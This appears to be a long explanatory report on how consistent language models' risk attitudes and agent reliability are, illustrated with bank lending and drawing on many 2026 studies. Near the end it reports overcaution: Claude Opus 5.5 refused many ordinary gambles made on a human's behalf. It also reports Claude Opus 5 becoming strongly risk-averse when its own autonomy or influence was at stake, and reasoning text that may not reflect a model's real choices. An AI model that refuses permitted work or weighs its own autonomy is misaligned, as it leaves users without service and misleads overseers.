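Every model was risk-averse, but β ranged from 0.0031 to 0.0114 (with returns in percent). A model with β above 5 / 875, or about 0.0057, would choose a portfolio with an expected return of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 10 over one with an expected return of 10 percent and a standard deviation of 30. GPT-4o, at 0.007, would therefore choose the safer portfolio, and GPT-4o mini, at 0.004, the riskier one. How the portfolios are presented can matter as much as the choice of model. Llama-3.1-8B had a β of 0.0091 when the portfolios were described in sentences and 0.0002 when they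 were listed in a compact table, so its advice would be cautious in the first case and nearly risk-neutral in the second.

### Improvements that lose votes

If a model prefers a loan at 9 percent interest to a lease, it should also prefer the same loan at 8 percent to that lease. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this kind of consistency with statements about matters such as religion, personal freedom and the protection of life. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most attractive, and had models choose between each version and each of 30 fixed alternatives. A model should choose a more attractive version over a given alternative at least as often as it chooses a less attractive one.

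GPT-5.4 met this condition in only 41 percent of the 3,000 comparisons without reasoning and in 59 percent with it. When it saw two versions side by side, it picked the better one 99 percent of the time. The failures appeared when it compared either version with something else. Reasoning also raised the scores of the two smaller GPT-5.4 models, but it lowered the score of the open-weight GLM-4.5 from 80 to 71 percent. Larger models were not reliably better, as GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full model.

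These scores make the models look worse than they are by counting a single small dip among seven versions as a failure, even though a steadily rising curve fitted the results well on average. They also make some models look better than they are, because a model that always picks the same alternative, however good the statement becomes, gets a perfect score. This matters for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score at 80 percent. Its win rates were nearly flat, and only 58 percent of its comparisons showed a statistically reliable upward trend.

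### Gambles, histories and people

Ge and colleagues, whose study of 20 models found that the order of options had little effect on reasoning models, also compared the models' choices with those of 360 people and of an imaginary chooser who always takes the higher expected payoff. The correlation with this chooser was 0.86 to 1 for the leading reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, below 0.5 for the leading conversational models, and 0.14 for the people. No leading model chose much like the people did. The highest correlation with the people's choices was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

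The low figure for people doesn't show that they chose incoherently, because a consistently risk-averse person would also disagree with the imaginary chooser. Ge and colleagues pooled everyone's answers, so 360 people with steady but different attitudes would look like one erratic person. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, similar to classic problems on which people depart from expected value.

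In a second comparison, Ge and colleagues replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. This is closer to a bank's work, since a loan file shows past payments rather than a probability of default. The leading reasoning models changed their choices moderately, while the conversational models moved much further from expected value. Most of the open-weight reasoning models also changed a great deal, so a model that scores well with stated odds may not do so with a file of records.

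Some of the change may be justified. A gamble with a 70 percent chance of 100 dollars can easily pay out 15 times in 20. Based on expected value, someone who knows the odds should prefer a sure 72 dollars, while someone who sees only those 20 outcomes will estimate the chance at 75 percent and should prefer the gamble.

Ge and colleagues also fitted a formula with four parameters to each model's choices between gambles and used it to predict choices they had held back. For the leading reasoning models, the correlation between predicted and actual choices was at least 0.94, whether the model saw odds or histories. For the conversational models, it was 0.55 to 0.87 with odds and 0.45 to 0.58 with histories. A risk officer could therefore use the fitted formula to forecast the reasoning models' choices between such gambles, and this predictability is much of what a deployer wants from coherence.

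### Coherent in whose interest?

A deployer can easily test whether a model's choices are coherent, because a program can generate thousands of budgets or gambles and check the answers without expert judgment. But passing shows only that some set of preferences explains the choices. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) formally separates irrational reasoning from misaligned values by treating irrationality as a loss that remains even after a model's values match the user's. Coherence tests address that loss but don't detect a mismatch in values.

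Coherence tests can miss large changes in a model's willingness to take risks. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) scored models on four axioms of rational choice, including transitivity, and found that models followed the axioms more closely when they reasoned first. When the researchers prompted Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, to act afraid, it refused almost every gamble, however favourable, but its score on the axioms fell only modestly. A bank that monitored only coherence could therefore fail to notice that its model had stopped approving loans.

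The opposite attitude can be just as unwelcome. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning models maximize expected gains by default when the prompt sets no other goal. Suppose such a model manages savings of 100,000 dollars and can stake everything on a 51 percent chance of doubling it. The bet is worth 102,000 dollars on average, so the model accepts it, and keeps accepting such bets as long as it wins. After ten bets, the client has about a 0.1 percent chance of having any money left. The model's choices all fit a single ranking of the options, but few savers would rank them that way.

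A deployer that knows which risk attitude it wants may be able to train a model to have it. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama-3.1-8B towards a β of 0.0045 and measured 0.0046 on portfolios that were new to the model but of the same kind as those in training. Training also nearly eliminated the model's preference for one label when the portfolios were identical, but five of 120 sets of three choices still formed cycles.

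A model's stated beliefs may not explain its choices either. Andrews cites an experiment by Yamin and colleagues (2026) in which the probabilities models reported did not fully account for their decisions. If a model refuses a loan and reports a 10 percent chance of default, a loan officer can't assume that the refusal was based on that figure.

Preferences measured from one-word answers may also change when the model reasons before choosing. Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their thinking first. Risk aversion rose in two and fell in two. Llama-3.1-8B's β dropped from 0.0091 to 0.0050, enough to move it from the safer to the riskier of the two portfolios above. The advantage of being listed first also grew. By their fitted equation, it affected Llama's choices as much as an extra 4.5 percentage points of expected return when the model answered at once, and about 14 points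 when it explained itself first. These results are compatible with those of Ge and colleagues, who tested specially trained reasoning models, because these four were mostly ordinary chat models told to think aloud. A bank whose agent writes out its reasoning has to measure the agent's preferences from the decisions it makes after reasoning, which takes many runs per case.

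## Whether a risk attitude carries over to other domains, stakes and people

A bank may want the model that handles its loans to manage the electrician's retirement savings too, but it can use the lending tests to predict how the model will behave only if the model's caution carries over. The same problem arises when the sums grow, or when the model starts deciding for a different person. Several experiments from 2026 examined these changes, and their results seem to conflict.

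### Separating the risk a model sees from the risk it takes

Sun and colleagues gave three tasks to 100 people and six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max. In the drone task, the participant steers a drone across a grid while an invisible wind pushes it off course. In the medical task, a simulated patient's vital signs change over 9 to 12 readings, and the participant decides how urgently the patient needs care. In the investment task, the participant sees 60 steps of price history for three assets and divides money among them.

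Participants also rated the danger in each task from 0 to 100. The researchers sorted the decisions into five categories, from 1 for the most cautious to 5 for the boldest. A bold drone pilot mostly flies forward, for example, while a cautious one spends more moves correcting for the wind. For each model and task, they then fitted a curve E(x), the average category that the model chooses when its danger rating, divided by 100, is x. The area under the curve is their score for risk attitude:

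A = ∫₀¹ E(x) dx

The score runs from 1 to 5, and a higher score means the model acts more boldly at the same level of perceived danger. The steepness of the curve measures how strongly the model responds when the danger rises. Suppose one model's average category falls in a straight line from 5 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, while another model always chooses 5 when its rating is below 50 and 1 when it is above. Both score 3, but the second model's choices change abruptly at 50.

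However, the score depends on the model's own danger ratings, and models may use the scale differently. If two models approve the same loans but one rates a typical file at 60 and the other at 40, the first will get a higher score for boldness. The drone task has a further weakness, because the model rates the danger after the flight, when it has read a summary that includes its collisions. The rating may therefore reflect how the flight went rather than the risk apparent while steering.

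### Repeated trials

Sun and colleagues ran each model 30 times in each of three fixed conditions per task to check repeatability. The table gives averages over the three tasks. The middle column is the standard deviation of the danger ratings as a percentage of their mean. The last column shows how often the model chose its most common category when its ratings were similar.

| Model | Variation in danger ratings | Decisions in the most common category |
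|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.2% | 99.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.0% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 87.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.0% | 88.0% |
| Grok 4 | 16.1% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 20.2% | 96.3% |

Qwen3-Max's results show why the two columns need separate attention. Its figure of 20.2 percent comes mostly from the drone task, where its ratings of identical conditions varied by 51.6 percent. It still made the same kind of decision whenever its ratings were similar, though the decision could change when the rating did. GPT-5.2 rated danger more consistently than Qwen3-Max, but its decisions varied more when its ratings were similar. Grok 4 was the least consistent in the medical task, where only 66 percent of its decisions fell in the most common category. If that share held at every level of perceived danger, two runs with similar ratings would lead to different categories of decision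 at least 45 percent of the time.

### Five models in the same order, and one reversed

The study's main result is that five of the six models kept the same order from most to least cautious in all three tasks. Of these five, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most cautious, followed by DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max and GPT-5.2. The sixth model, Grok 4, was the boldest of all with the drone and the most cautious with patients and investments.

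With Grok 4 included, the six models have the same order only on the medical and investment tasks. Sun and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of models that keep their order between two tasks minus the number that switch, divided by the total number of pairs. Between the drone task and either of the others, Grok 4 switches order with all five other models and the remaining ten of the 15 pairs keep their order, so τ = (10 − 5) / 15 = 0.33. Random orders would give a τ at least this far from zero about 47 percent of the time.

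The agreement among the other five models is unlikely to be luck. If each task ranked five models at random, all three rankings would match once in 14,400 cases. Even if a researcher could drop any one of six models to get a match, this would happen less than once in 2,000 cases. But the rankings could match without a risk attitude that carries over between tasks, because a model that habitually gives high danger ratings would look bold in all of them.

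Removing Grok 4 also hides the reversal that a buyer most needs to know about. A firm that had tested Grok 4 only with the drone would have expected it to be the boldest investor of the six models, when it was actually the most cautious. If these six models were a random sample, the share of models that behave like this could be anywhere from under 1 percent to 64 percent. People are not a safer standard, since the ranking of Alcoa's employees by risk attitude hardly carried over from insurance to retirement investing.

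Even among the five models, the ranking by steepness of the curves changed from task to task. A model could therefore rank as the second most cautious of the five in both lending and investing, but cut its lending sharply as risk rises while hardly changing its portfolio in a turbulent market. A bank loses most when risks are high, so its risk officer would need to measure this response separately for each task.

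### Simple gambles

Gambles with stated odds avoid the problem of danger ratings, because every model receives the same probabilities. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, used such gambles to test how steady the newest models are. In the basic choice, a model could take a sure amount, set between 5 and 15 tokens, or a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. The tokens were points with no use outside the game. The researchers asked each question 50 times and estimated the certainty equivalent as the sure amount that the model would choose over the gamble half the time.

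They then changed the order of the options, the format of the answer and the presentation (all 11 sure amounts together or one at a time). They also tried 37 rewordings and 31 added sentences, such as a remark that a financial adviser would review the answer. The figures below are in tokens, and lower figures mean steadier choices.

| Model | Standard deviation between runs | Shift with order | Shift with presentation | Range over rewordings |
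|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.950 | 1.459 | 0.860 |

Three of the four models were almost perfectly steady. Claude Opus 5 was the least steady on every measure, although one passage of the study describes it as the most stable. Its certainty equivalent differed by 1.459 tokens, or 15 percent of the gamble's expected value, depending on whether the sure amounts were shown together or separately.

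The zeros are less exact than they look, because the sure amounts rise in steps of one token. A model that gambles when offered 9 and accepts 10 gets a certainty equivalent of about 9.5, so the test can't detect a change in its real switching point from 9.2 to 9.8. The figures for rewordings also exclude the 20% of versions that varied most. Still, these models are far steadier than most of those in the earlier experiments on wording, and a certainty equivalent of 9.5 is as close to risk-neutral as this test can show.

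### From 10 dollars to 10 million

A model can be consistent on one gamble and still change its risk attitude when the stakes rise. Mikaelson and colleagues tested this by replacing the tokens with dollars and using gambles that paid either half or one and a half times their expected value. They raised the expected value from 10 dollars to 10 million and measured how much of that value each model would give up for certainty.

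| Model | Given up at $10 | Given up at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% |

At the highest stakes, Claude Sonnet 5 would accept a sure 7.6 million dollars instead of an even chance of 5 or 15 million. Two weaker models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4 percent of risk neutrality throughout. The prompt stated the gamble's expected value, so poor arithmetic can't explain the stronger models' caution.

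Growing caution can be reasonable. Someone whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of the payoff would give up about 13 percent of the expected value of these gambles at every scale. Many people give up a larger share as the stakes grow, which makes sense for a household because losing its home is much worse than losing a week's wages. A large bank that makes thousands of separate bets has less reason to give up 2.4 million dollars on one of them. Whichever attitude the bank wants, a trial with small sums will mislead it. Mikaelson and colleagues give the example of a risk-neutral fund manager who tests a model on a small account, then gives it the whole portfolio and finds that the model is much more cautious than expected.

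Higher stakes have less orderly effects when the model must also consider another person's reaction. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) asked ten models to split sums of 20 to 200,000 rupees with a partner, who could refuse the offer only in the ultimatum game. They collected 150 answers for each combination of game, sum and starting wealth, and compared the ultimatum offers with those in a 2011 experiment in India, in which people offered a smaller share as the stakes rose.

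In the ultimatum game, only Gemini 1.5 Pro steadily reduced the share it offered as the sum grew. Its offers averaged 2 percent, compared with 19 percent for the people. DeepSeek-R1 offered about 4 percent, with little change above the smallest sum. The other eight models offered shares that rose and fell as the stakes increased. Cook and colleagues tested mostly smaller open-weight models in the dictator game and found that the size of the sum made no meaningful difference.

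These results do not contradict the growing caution in simple gambles, because an ultimatum offer depends on more than risk attitude. A cautious proposer may offer more to avoid a refusal. But a partner who would reject 2 rupees out of 20 may well accept 2,000 out of 20,000, so high stakes are also a reason to offer a smaller share. A steady risk attitude could therefore produce a share that rises or falls with the stakes, though it would hardly explain one that rises, falls and rises again.

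Wording may account for some of that movement. In one version of the ultimatum game, Polachek and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to respond as if it were human. The prompt already opened with that instruction, but repeating it raised the average offer of seven of the ten models.

### Deciding for someone else

Banks mostly use models to make decisions about other people's money. Mikaelson and colleagues gave nine models three versions of the token gamble, with the tokens going to the model itself, another AI system or a human. Five of the nine were more cautious for a human than for themselves.

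| Model | Certainty equivalent for itself | For a human |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 |

Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-8B showed no meaningful difference. When the researchers also told the models that each token was worth 10 dollars to the person, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro became more cautious too, but GPT-5.6 Sol still didn't change.

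The prompt asked the models to estimate what the person would prefer. Most people are risk-averse, so a model that becomes more cautious may be reasonably predicting what its client wants. Its risk attitude does not carry over by the definition used here, but a client may be better off with it. GPT-5.6 Sol is easier to predict, but for the same reason it may be a poor choice for a cautious saver who has given it no instructions about risk.

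The model's own role can matter as much as the identity of the person who benefits. In one of Cook and colleagues' versions of the dictator game, the model advised "Player A", who had the money, and in another it took Player A's place. Mistral Small 3.2 advised giving away about 6 percent of the money, but gave away about 51 percent when it was Player A. Llama 4 Scout went from about 1 percent to about 45 percent. Other models hardly changed, including OLMo 2, which favoured a roughly even split in both roles. A bank that has tested a model as an adviser should therefore test it again before letting it make the decisions itself.

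### The same choice inside a different task

Mikaelson and colleagues also placed their gambles in 13 realistic situations, such as choosing a crop variety or planning public transport. Most models stayed close to risk-neutral in nearly all of them. The exception most relevant to a bank was a scenario in which the model manages a pension fund for schoolteachers. It must choose between a fund with a guaranteed annual return and one that returns 12 percent or 2 percent a year with equal probability, an average of 7 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse in this scenario, though they were risk-neutral in almost all the others.

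Over ten years, the safe fund turns 100 dollars into 179 if it returns 6 percent a year. The risky one turns it into either 311 or 122, for an average of 216. A model that chooses the safe fund gives up 37 dollars on average to avoid an even chance of ending up with 57 dollars less. Claude Opus 5, which also chose the safe fund, argued, as a trustee might, that the pension fund owes fixed payments and that teachers near retirement can't make up a shortfall. But a bank that had tested these models only on abstract gambles would have expected them to take the risk.

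Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the 13 situations, most of all when the gamble concerned its own autonomy or influence. Its behavior is therefore harder to predict from simple tests than that of the other leading models, though it may also adapt better to duties that a plain gamble doesn't include.

A logically unrelated task can change which option a model chooses. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.3-70B. The models were given the same choices with no surrounding task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In one experiment they compared 15 countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture, and in the other they chose between 50 outcomes, including sums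 of money, lives saved and animals rescued.

In the country experiment, changing the surrounding task significantly changed Llama-3.3-70B's preferences in 37 percent of comparisons between two tasks. Paraphrasing the prompt did so in 10 percent of comparisons, and changing the temperature did so in 5 percent. A test that only rewords the questions would therefore miss most of the task's effect.

Trhlik and colleagues estimated the utility of each of the 50 outcomes in each of the five settings. The ratio of two utilities gives an exchange rate, such as how much money the model treats as equal to one life. For each pair of outcomes, they divided the largest exchange rate across the settings by the smallest. The median result was 2.47, and 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For exchange rates between money and human life, the median was 1.89, so the dollar value that a model's choices placed on a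 life nearly doubled from one setting to another.

The figure of 2.47 compares the two most extreme of five settings, while the typical change between two settings was a factor of 1.55. Ratios also exaggerate changes when the utility in the denominator is small. For example, if one outcome has a utility of 2 and another's utility falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the exchange rate doubles from 10 to 20. The broad order of the outcomes was much the same in all five settings, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings.

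It is also unclear whether the models' preferences changed. A model that writes a Reddit post may be imitating what a Reddit user would say, and Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate this explanation from a change in preferences. The distinction matters little to a bank if the model's recommendation changes. A bank that uses one model to write a cheerful newsletter about investment funds and to advise clients on the same funds can't assume that the model will rank them the same way in both tasks.

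Cook and colleagues found a similar effect when they disguised the dictator game as a currency trade. A trader can offer a buyer a discount but will receive the full market price if the buyer refuses, so any discount is a gift, as in the original game. Most models shared the money fairly evenly in the original game, but their offers moved towards zero in the currency version. A bank may want this, since a trading agent that shared evenly would give away half of each position. The result also means that generosity in a standard fairness test is weak evidence of how a model will trade.

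### Have newer models settled on one rule?

Mikaelson and colleagues compared older and newer models from seven families and found that most had become steadier and closer to risk-neutral. In the token gamble, the certainty equivalent of OpenAI's full-size models rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The story around the gamble also influenced newer models much less. The context shifted GPT-4o's choices in 10 of 21 versions of the gamble and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 13. The pension fund was the only context that shifted the choices of Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and the successors of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

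Their explanation is that newer models calculate the expected value and act on it. The calculation gives the same answer however the question is worded, so a model that relies on it will be consistent without having anything like a personality. Older models could do the calculation too. When they did not choose the option with the higher expected value, most of these models had still stated that value in at least 93 percent of cases, but based their choice on some detail of the story instead. GPT-4o chose the higher expected value without discussing the story in 35 percent of its answers, compared with 93 percent for GPT-5.6.

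This evidence comes from the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what determined their choices. The explanation also doesn't account for why, in the same study, GPT-5.6 Sol gave up about 8 percent of the expected value at 10 million dollars even though the prompt supplied the expected value. The trend also had exceptions. GLM-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick were more cautious than their predecessors in purely numerical gambles, and Claude Opus 5 was still highly sensitive to context.

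A smaller test suggests that any clear rule can make a model's choices steady. In some stories, a low outcome had a stated and irreversible consequence, such as a bridge closing or a bank being seized. Models avoided the gamble in these stories under nearly every wording, even when its expected value was higher. In other stories, a low outcome meant only less of something, such as revenue, and the prompt didn't say how much that mattered. Rewording these stories moved the models' switching points several times as far as rewording the first kind. The comparison used only three stories of each kind, but a lender could try applying the result. "Decline if a default would breach the capital limit" is likely to produce steadier decisions than "be careful with large loans".

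Claude Opus 5.5, the newest Anthropic model in the study, was also inconsistent in whether it answered at all. It refused so often that the researchers left it out of the main analysis. It refused 69 percent of requests to choose tokens on a human's behalf and 33 percent of requests set in human situations. In one story about its own autonomy, it refused 89 percent of the time when the gamble was listed first and 1 percent when the sure option was. The refusals came from a safety filter that gives no reasons. A bank whose model behaved this way would have to send many ordinary decisions to its staff.

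### Can a deployer set the attitude?

If a bank could give a model the attitude it wants, it would have less need for an attitude that carries over by itself. The simplest method is to describe a character for the model to play. Cook and colleagues gave their models 60 invented personas, such as a secretary in Dallas and an accountant, and collected about 25,000 dictator-game answers from each model. Persona explained about 65 percent of the variation in the answers of Gemma 3, a Google model, but no more than 6 percent for any other model. When the Mistral model played the accountant, it still offered 45 percent of the money, and the persona affected only the language it used to justify the offer, which became professional.

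A more direct method changes the model's internal numbers. Cook and colleagues recorded these numbers while a model read a prompt describing a "rationally optimizing agent", and again when the prompt said "fair and equitable agent". The difference between the two recordings is called a control vector. Adding a multiple of it while the model runs pushes the answers towards self-interest, and subtracting it pushes them towards fairness. They built the vectors from the currency version of the game, but the vectors also worked in the ordinary version, so the steering carried over between two descriptions of the same problem. A bank can use this method only on open-weight models.

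Steering was much less reliable in a job-search task that measured patience. The model receives a wage offer and can accept it permanently, or collect unemployment benefit and wait for another offer. The offer w is worth accepting if

w / (1 − δ) ≥ b + δV

where b is the benefit, V is the expected value of continuing the search with a new offer, and δ is the discount factor, which says how much a dollar in the next period is worth today. A patient searcher has a δ close to 1 and turns down more offers. The researchers found the wage at which each model started to accept and worked backwards to δ.

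The average estimates of δ lay mostly between 0.2 and 0.8, far below the usual figures for people. For a given model and description, δ typically varied with wages and benefits by a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3, whereas a stable attitude to time would have kept it constant. When the offers were described as a job rather than a financial asset, δ rose by 0.46 for Mistral Small 3.1 and fell by 0.38 for Phi 4, a small Microsoft model. A control vector for risk tolerance changed Phi 4's patience over a wide range but had no effect on Gemma 3's. Most of these models have between 7 and 27 billion parameters, and larger ones may be easier or harder to steer. Even so, a bank that has steered a model successfully in one task still has to check the result in the next.

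### How steady and unsteady results can both be right

Much of the apparent conflict disappears if we separate how the models rank in caution from how cautious each one is. In the experiment with rising stakes, GPT-5.6 Sol was the least cautious of the four leading models at both $10 and $10 million, and Claude Sonnet 5 was the most cautious at both. By the standard that Sun and colleagues used, the models' attitudes carried over. But all four became 8 to 14 percentage points more cautious as the stakes rose. A bank could therefore use the ranking to choose the most cautious model, but not to predict which gambles a model will accept.

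The kind of choice also matters. The expected value of an even chance of 20 tokens is easy to calculate, but there is no formula for how many dollars a life is worth or how much of a windfall to share. Trhlik and colleagues found the largest shifts where objective facts gave the models least guidance. This fits the finding that models are steadier when the prompt makes clear which rule applies. Most lending decisions fall in between, because the bank can calculate its expected profit but may also care about hardship, reputation or a customer's future business.

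Differences between models explain some of the rest, since the studies of steering and surrounding tasks mainly used smaller or older models. But the same model can also be consistent in one study and inconsistent in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most repeatable ratings and decisions of the six models tested on the drone, patient and investment tasks. In the games with rupees, however, its offers varied with the stakes, and it gave more to partners who couldn't refuse than to those who could. Llama 4 Maverick stayed nearly risk-neutral from $10 to $10 million, but in the dictator game it gave away about 18 percentage points more when it played in the first person than when it advised someone else.

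A bank can measure how the attitude changes instead of assuming that it stays the same. For loans, it could raise the chance of default step by step until the model switches from approving to declining, and repeat the test for different loan sizes and types of customer. A risk-neutral lender would switch at about 18 percent on the van loan. If the model switches at 15 percent for loans of 15,000 dollars and at 9 percent for otherwise similar loans of 1.5 million, its attitude has not carried over, and a forecast based on small loans would be wrong for large ones. But if the bank finds the same two switching points whenever it repeats the tests, it can forecast the model's decisions for both loan sizes, and it may well want the extra caution on large loans.

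## Decisions made over many steps

A bank that has measured where a model switches from approving to declining knows only about single decisions. An agent that takes the electrician's loan from application to payout makes many decisions. It pulls the credit record, compares the stated income with tax returns, works out the debt ratio, fills in the bank's form and schedules the payment. If the job has 20 steps and one uncorrected mistake spoils it, an agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes the job correctly 82 percent of the time (0.99²⁰). At 95 percent per step, the figure is 36 percent.

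This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the agent never fixes them. If the agent errs in 5 percent of steps but fixes four out of five errors, its success rate rises back to 82 percent. One mistake can also cause others. For example, an agent that misreads the income at the second step may use the wrong figure in the remaining 18. Evaluators therefore learn more from running the whole job several times than from combining the error rates of single steps.

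### Success in any run and in every run

There are two common ways to sum up repeated runs. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p and the runs are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

At p = 0.9 and k = 8, at least one run is practically certain to succeed, but all eight succeed only 43 percent of the time. Pass@k is useful to a programmer who can test eight versions of a program and keep one that works. Pass^k is more useful to a bank paying refunds, because it can't try eight amounts on a customer and then keep the correct one.

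As with the flip rate, the average success rate is not enough to calculate pass^k. If an agent succeeds 90 percent of the time, its pass^8 is 43 percent when every task has the same chance of success, but 90 percent when it always fails the same tenth of the tasks. The bank should much prefer an agent that always fails the same tasks, because it can identify those tasks and give them to its staff.

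The measure pass^k comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark that simulates customer service. According to the newsletter post *build for reliability*, the best models at the time completed fewer than half of τ-bench's retail tasks in a single run, and fewer than a quarter in all eight runs. Newer benchmarks have adopted the measure. *ORAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on planning and scheduling problems, reports both pass@3 and pass^3 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

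### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues ran a broad test of this kind on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency across identical runs, robustness to disturbances, predictability (which they define as well-judged confidence), and safety (how rare and mild an agent's harmful actions are).

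One of the researchers' two benchmarks was the airline part of τ-bench. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings, and changes flights or issues refunds under the airline's rules. It succeeds only if the database ends up in the correct state. Because 24 of the original 50 tasks contained errors, the researchers used the other 26. The second, GAIA, has 165 questions with short answers that a general assistant must find by browsing the web, reading files or running code.

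They measure outcome consistency as

C = (1/T) Σ (2p̂_t − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and p̂_t is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at task t. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if the runs split evenly. The formula is closely related to the flip rate, because (2p − 1)² = 1 − 2 × 2p(1 − p). But it compares success and failure, not decisions. Two failed runs count as consistent even if one refunds too much and the other cancels the wrong flight.

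The table shows three of the models. The figures come from Princeton's online dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, including its τ-bench (airline, clean) pages for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku, and its *Benchmark* page for GAIA.

| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, customer service | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
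| Success rate, general assistant | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| Outcome consistency, customer service | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Outcome consistency, general assistant | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the success rate on the general-assistant questions nearly doubled while outcome consistency hardly changed. Claude 3 Haiku's outcome consistency of 0.84 matches the best of the 15 models, but only because it failed nearly every time. This is one reason to be careful with the finding that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones.

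The customer-service scores rest on very little data. Rabanser and colleagues describe five runs per task, but these scores fit three. A success rate of 79.5 percent is 62 successes in 78 attempts (26 tasks run three times), and no whole number of successes in 130 attempts (five runs) gives that figure. If each task was run three times, GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and Claude 3 Haiku on seven, so each model differs from the next in consistency by a single task. GPT-5.5 would have succeeded in all three runs on 18 or 19 tasks, a pass^3 of about 70 percent, and at least once on 23 or 24, a pass@3 of about 90 percent.

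The general-assistant result is more reliable because it is based on five runs of 165 questions. GPT-5.5's consistency of 0.60 on these questions means that, for two runs on the same question, one succeeds and the other fails about 25 percent of the time. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever the model supported it, so consistency could be lower in ordinary use.

### The same actions in a different order?

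An auditor who wants to know how an agent decided on a refund will also care whether it works the same way each time. Rabanser and colleagues compare two runs by how often the agent takes each type of action and, separately, by the order of the actions. They score order by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one run's list of actions into the other's. On the general-assistant questions, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for frequency and 0.53 for order. Other models were also less consistent in the order of their actions than in how often they took each type.

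This interpretation may be wrong, because the two scores use different scales. Suppose a refund agent looks up the customer, looks up the booking, checks the policy and pays. If a second run swaps the two lookups, the mix scores 1 and the order 0.5, as the researchers' description suggests. If the second run instead does the two lookups, repeats them in the same order, and never checks the policy or pays, the mix scores 0.69 (using base-2 logarithms) and the order 0.5. These scores are close to GPT-5.5's, but the second run skipped the policy check and the payment, which should worry a bank far more than a change of order.

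GPT-5.5's use of resources also varied. It scored 0.84 for steady resource use in customer service and 0.61 on the general-assistant questions. Under the researchers' formula, this means the standard deviation of quantities such as cost and running time averaged about 17 percent of the mean in customer service and about 49 percent on the general questions.

### Technical faults and rephrased requests

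To test robustness, Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail in 20 percent of calls, for example with a timeout or a server error. On the general-assistant questions, 14 of the 15 models kept at least 95 percent of their original success rate, while GPT-5.2 kept 62 percent. The researchers also had GPT-4o rewrite each request in five ways that imitate real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. On the rewritten requests, the median model kept 82 percent of its success rate, and the worst kept 66 percent.

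Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models handle real technical failures but have trouble when the phrasing changes. However, their fault test was milder than it sounds. In their published pseudocode, the program that injects faults into 20 percent of calls also retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and then 70 percent chance of recovery. The agent therefore encounters a failure in only about 2 percent of its calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

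The effect of phrasing also depended on the task. GPT-5.5 lost 9 percent of its success rate on the general questions but nothing in customer service. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a misreading does less damage in an airline's booking system, which allows only a few valid actions, than on the open web, where an agent may start a completely different search. A bank could apply this by giving its agent a few narrow tools instead of a general web browser.

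### Does the agent know when it will fail?

After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. If the ratings were informative, a bank could let the agent act when it is confident and send the other cases to a person. The calibration score compares stated confidence with actual success:

Calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

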